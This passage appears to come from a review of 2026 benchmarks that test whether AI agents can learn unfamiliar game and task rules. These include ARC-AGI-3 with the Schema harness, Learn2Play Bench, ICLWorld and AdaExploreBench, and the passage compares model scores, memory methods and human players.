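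The scores in the table should be treated as approximate. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 with the complete system averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, nearly 12 points more than in the table. The tighter limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the gap, since the main run cleared all its levels on each of these games in fewer than 1,000 actions. Repeated runs may vary this much, and if so, the 10.6-point difference for certification is weak evidence by itself. However, all four changes lowered the score, and the individual cases show plausible reasons.

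Schema also provides evidence on whether practice explains the high scores. GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April 2026, after the benchmark's launch, so its developer could have trained it on the public games or imitations of them, though the hidden games remained private. Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026, when only three preview games from 2025 were public. Its near-perfect score with Schema is therefore good evidence that a model can learn such games without practising on them. However, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and Zeng and colleagues could study them while designing the harness.

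The same design also worked on other benchmarks, which makes it less likely that Schema depends on special knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 with the basic harness, over three runs at medium effort. At maximum effort the averages were 20.3 and 18.0, so Schema made less difference when the model reasoned for longer.

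In one DiG-bench game, an agent had to find out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d were acceptable. It could test any string before a quiz, so it could choose examples that would identify the rule.

| Program's current rule | Strings tested next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in a | ba | Rejected, so the rule is wrong |
| Starts and ends in a | aba, ac | Both accepted, so "ac" refutes the rule |
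| More a's than b's | baa, abba, cad | Accepted, rejected, accepted, as predicted |

The agent then classified all eight strings in the quiz correctly, which had a 1 in 256 chance of happening by guessing. In the text adventures, the designers had to make sure that the accounts gave enough information to determine the rule, whereas here the agent had to get that information itself by choosing tests for which rival rules would give different results.

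A learned rule can also remain useful for a long time. In MazeBench, a large three-dimensional maze, Astra with Schema learned that the player slides on ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it entered a new icy room, added only the room's layout to its program and found a 38-move route to a gem. Every move went as the program predicted. By then the conversation had been compacted dozens of times, but the rule was still in the saved program.

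### Fixed rules and fixed goals

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's scores as proof of artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format and that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world.

Deterministic rules make learning easier, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. One wrong prediction therefore shows that a program is wrong. Schema relies on this when it checks a program against the history or stops a plan. If a refuelling station worked only 70% of the time, a single failure would show little. The agent would have to try the station repeatedly to estimate how reliable it was, using up an action each time.

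The goals are closed-ended because a designer has set a winning condition for every level. The agent has to discover that condition, and the game moves to the next level when the agent meets it. In an open-ended setting, the agent would also have to decide which goals were worth pursuing and when it had achieved them. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

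## Games with counterintuitive rules, played repeatedly

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions an agent needs to finish an unfamiliar game. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent plays a game better the fifth or tenth time than the first. They wrote 20 text games in which common sense is a poor guide. In SynergyCorp, an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion and working hard does not. The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to work out the rules from the text that follows each action. Each attempt, called an episode, ends with a score, and the agent can apply what it learned to later episodes.

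Ten of the games repeat exactly. In Castaway, for example, the player can memorise the map of an island. The other ten change their characters, objects or layout from one episode to the next but keep the same rules. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay fixed while the menu changes. Agents play the five hardest games for ten episodes and the rest for five. They go through each series three times, with no memory of earlier runs. Each of the five hardest games counts three times as much in the averages as each of the others, so together they have half the total weight.

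### Level and improvement

Li and colleagues express scores as percentages of a reference score, which for 14 games is the known maximum. Two of their four measures describe how well an agent plays. The peak is its best episode, and the mean is its average over all episodes. The other two describe improvement. The gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few (two at each end in a five-episode game, three in a ten-episode one). The slope is the number of points per episode along a straight line fitted to the scores. Two made-up players show the difference:

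| Player | Scores in five episodes | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 20, 30, 50, 90, 60 | 90 | 50 | +50 | +14 |

A player with steadily high scores may have worked out the rules during the first episode, or may never have needed to, so high scores are weak evidence of learning between episodes. When Li and colleagues erased Claude Opus 5's memory after every episode, it still had a peak of 53.4 and a mean of 36.6, although its gain was −5.1. With its memory erased this way, it averaged 90.3 in Lost and Found, where the player has to return lost property to its owner, so that game hardly tests learning between episodes.

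The main results for models come from OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets a model use files and run code.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 |
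| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | +4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

Opus 5.5 played best, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Qwen's lower average may have left it more room to improve.

### The best people and the best agents

The best human players had a higher peak score than any model but a lower mean score than Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5. Trying new strategies can produce this pattern, because a failed attempt lowers the mean but not the peak. An agent that repeats a fairly good strategy keeps its mean high but may never find a better strategy. In the games that repeat exactly, Li and colleagues measured how similar the actions in each episode were to those in the next, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity averaged 0.54 for the top three people in each game and 0.66 for agents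 based on Opus 5. After a drop in score, people set a personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time.

The way Li and colleagues chose the human records also raises the human peak. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the top human row uses the student with the highest peak in that game. The row can combine up to 20 people, all selected on the measure where they beat the models. An agent's peak is an average over its three series. In GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average peak of 72.6 with a standard deviation of 45.4. Three numbers with that average and spread must include at least one that is 98.8 or more, so the model's best series came close to the best person's 99.9. Selection may also explain some of the difference in recovery after a bad episode, since people with high peaks are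 likely to have set personal bests. The recovery comparison uses only 39 drops in the human scores.

The average participant had a lower peak than every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini. But participants could not use code, which matters a lot in some games. In Model Auditor, the player tests an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's coefficients, and in the next episode it checked whether its solution was the only one that fitted. It scored 100 both times. The two best human players had almost stopped testing by then. One ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over the five episodes, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0.

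The harness made a large difference, as in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. In Claude Code, its developer's own tool, Opus 5 reached a peak of 81.8 and a mean of 62.3, better than the newer Opus 5.5 did in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. The best people led Opus 5 in Claude Code by only 2.5 points, less than the 4.4-point standard deviation of that agent's peak between series.

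### Complete records and summaries

An agent can carry its experience forward as a full record of what it did and what happened, or as a shorter summary of the lessons. The full record preserves the evidence but is long. Li and colleagues compared six methods, all using the same model.

| Method | What the agent has from earlier episodes | Kimi K3, peak | Kimi K3, slope | Opus 5, peak | Opus 5, slope |
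|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 54.7 | +0.42 | 53.4 | −1.08 |
| Memory | Complete records | 63.3 | +4.69 | 60.9 | +2.87 |
| Reflexion | Lessons written after each episode | 61.6 | +3.35 | 64.8 | +2.93 |
| EvoTest | A guiding prompt and a small program, both revised after each episode | 62.4 | +1.01 | 66.1 | +2.52 |
| ReasoningBank | Short lessons from successes and failures | 59.9 | +2.59 | 60.2 | +2.85 |
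| Agent Workflow Memory | Step-by-step plans from successful episodes only | 56.1 | +0.62 | 50.7 | +0.43 |

With Kimi K3, complete records had the best peak, gain and slope, and tied for the best mean. One run of GemForge suggests why. Opus 5, using EvoTest, had tried to combine two of the more valuable gems only once, when jade and opal produced worthless slag. By the fifth episode, its guiding prompt forbade all combinations at that level and the next, including one that would have worked. The run scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points out of a possible 791.

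One failure rules out only the recipe that was tried, but the summary ruled out a whole class of recipes, and the model followed the summary in later episodes. A model that has access to the full record can infer that it has tried only one pair.

But records do not guarantee that a model will draw the right conclusion. In another run of GemForge, Opus 5 had access to its earlier episodes in OpenCode, yet after a failed combination it treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. Summaries can also work well in this game. With Kimi K3, EvoTest peaked at 81.8, compared with 28.6 for complete records. Li and colleagues say that the jade and opal case does not prove that summarising causes the overall difference.

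With Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion both had higher peaks than complete records, and the slopes of four methods were almost equal. Averaged over Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, complete records had the best mean, gain and slope, while Reflexion had the best peak. The advantage of complete records therefore depends on the model and the measure, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between series.

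Complete records are also expensive, because the harness sends them again with every action. With Opus 5 they cost an estimated $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion. OpenCode lets the model decide when to look back, and it reached a higher peak than any of the six methods with both Kimi K3 and Opus 5. GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode than with any of the six, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at deciding when to look back.

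Li and colleagues suggest linking each learned rule to the interactions that support it, so that an agent can go back to the evidence. Schema already does something similar on ARC-AGI-3 when it checks its program against the recorded actions.

### New characters, same rules

To measure the effect of changing a game's surface, Li and colleagues ran the ten changing games for ten episodes, then ran them again with the same instance repeated. The table shows the slopes for five models in OpenCode.

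| Model | Same instance each time | New instance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Most models improved more slowly when the game instance changed than when it repeated. Sonnet 5 improved the fastest of all on a repeated instance, but it improved less than half as fast when the instance changed. Much of its improvement on the repeated instance may have come from remembering which moves had worked.

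The tenth episode of SynergyCorp shows the benefit of learning a rule that transfers to new cases. The player has 30 actions to win over a series of bosses, and objects on each boss's desk indicate what that boss likes. Opus 5 had learned this connection, so it often chose an effective action immediately, and it scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. In Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini made a worse mistake. It served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the five episodes, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Opus 5 worked out a rule based on five features of the food and applied it to each new menu.

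A model can learn the rules of a game and still plan badly. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. For example, an actor next to a scholar haunts both rooms, and a guest with a lantern must not have the room with a mirror. Opus 5 had written down both rules, but it gave each arriving guest a room that was safe then, and had no safe room left for the last actor. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for guests with fewer safe options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests also changed, so the new plan is better evidence of learning than the score.

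### One task under three rules

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested more directly whether agents can act on a new rule. The benchmark has 110 tasks on a computer and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot, each with one goal and three alternative rules. In one task, the agent has to open a safe cell on several Minesweeper boards. Depending on the rule, the correct cell is the one whose neighbouring clues have the smallest sum, the one with the most unopened neighbours, or the one nearest the top left corner. An agent that ignores the rule and follows a habit can consistently satisfy at most one of the three rules. Three models that received only the goal succeeded on at most 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks.

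The agent gets the rule either as text or as a video of a person applying it. Text tests only whether the agent can follow a stated rule, while a video also requires it to infer the rule. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 81.8% of computer tasks with either form. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 75.5% with text and 77.3% with video. The other four models averaged 6.1 points lower with video than with text, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the largest gap, at 9.1 points.

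Across all six models, video was a particular disadvantage for rules about which procedure to follow (9.6 points) and which label to assign (7.9 points). It was not a disadvantage for rules about formatting or arrangement, probably because the finished result shows those rules directly.

Liu and colleagues then made the tasks progressively less like the demonstration. A replay restores the demonstrated situation, a new instance changes the data, and a different environment also swaps the application for one with another layout and style. The table shows average success rates on computer tasks. Only 13 easy tasks allowed a replay, so the first two columns of results cover those tasks and the last two cover a broader set of 37.

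| Models and form of the rule | Replay (13 tasks) | New instance (13 tasks) | New instance (37 tasks) | Different environment (37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, text | 81% | 85% | 73% | 70% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, video | 100% | 88% | 77% | 77% |
| Other four models, text | 58% | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Other four models, video | 85% | 46% | 20% | 32% |

The large drop in performance occurs at the first step, and only with video. In a replay, the agent can copy the actions in the video without understanding the rule, and the weaker models seem to have done this much of the time. A text rule contains no actions to copy. Moving to a different application lowered the performance of the two strongest models little or not at all, and the others improved, perhaps because some of the replacement applications were easier to use.

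Robot tasks were much harder. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 26% with text rules and 28% with video rules, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 24% and 28%. With video rules, Opus 5.5 scored 36% on replays, 27% on new instances and 12% in a different environment with another robot arm and different friction. Each figure covers a slightly different set of 14 to 17 tasks, so one task is worth six or seven percentage points.

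These main results use only the third version of each rule, on which GPT-6 Astra happened to do best. On the 37 computer tasks, with video, Astra succeeded on 49%, 49% and 76% under the three versions, and GLM-5.3-Flash on 30%, 27% and 22%. Astra therefore led by 54 points under the third version but only 19 under the first. Astra solved 14 tasks (38%) under all three versions, out of a possible 18, its total under each of the two harder versions. Its successes were fairly consistent, but testing only the third version would have made it look twice as reliable.

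Before acting, each agent in this experiment also answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the robot questions correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. On the computer, it answered 97% correctly and completed 58%. In one robot task, it had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a given order. It identified the order and began with the right block, but the block did not settle into its cell, and the agent gave up after several attempts to grasp it again. Recognising a rule among several options is easier than stating it, so these scores may overstate how well agents inferred the rules. Even so, much of the difficulty in the robot tasks clearly came from moving the objects.

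### Choosing what to test

The rules in both benchmarks stay fixed while the agent learns. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule about halfway through without telling the agent, which has to gather its own evidence. In one of the 256 scenarios, the agent supervises a production line. Each case has eight numbers, such as the hours of labour remaining and the trend in output, and the agent has to choose among four increasingly strong interventions. Three of the eight numbers determine which intervention earns the highest reward. Before each of 12 batches of cases, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see the reward for all four interventions in each. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three relevant numbers is replaced by another of the eight, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses.

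Wang and colleagues scored choices so that random guessing averages 0 and perfect play scores 100. They tested eight models, not including Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The next table gives the results for five of the eight.

| Model | Score | Test cases per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 |
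| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 |

The better models generally tested more, but DeepSeek ran the most tests and came third. To find out whether more testing would help, the researchers required the models to run tests before every batch. Across the seven models in this experiment, the average number of test cases rose from 43 to 63, while the score fell by 1.4 points. GPT-6 Luna ran three times as many tests as before and did slightly worse.

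In the standard setup, the agent can no longer see the cases it has already decided, though it can still see its own tests. When the researchers left the old cases visible, scores rose by 10.3 points on average. Wang and colleagues infer that the models can learn from good evidence but choose uninformative tests. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the tests directly. The old cases, which numbered 88 by the final batch, also added far more evidence than the compulsory tests did. They came from the same source as the cases the agent still had to decide, so they might have helped even an agent that chose its tests well.

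GPT-6 Sol failed differently in one run. After the rule changed, it isolated the effect of the output trend by testing two cases that differed only in that number. The results showed that a rising trend now required stronger intervention, the reverse of the earlier rule. The agent correctly replaced the number that the rule no longer used, but it kept applying the old rule for the trend. On a case with sharply falling output, it chose the strongest intervention and scored −0.33, when the best choice would have scored 0.50.

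Across the eight models, agents identified 34% of the changes to which numbers mattered but only 11% of the reversals, although a reversal counted as identified only if the agent had the direction right both before and after it. The six models that had learned something before the change scored 27 points lower on average in the next batch, and all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

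Complete records are also less dependable when the rule changes. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that scored lower when it could see its old cases, dropping from 37.7 to 33.8. It ran 17 tests per scenario instead of 42 and almost never repeated an old test after the change. Its score probably fell because it relied on cases that the earlier rule had produced.
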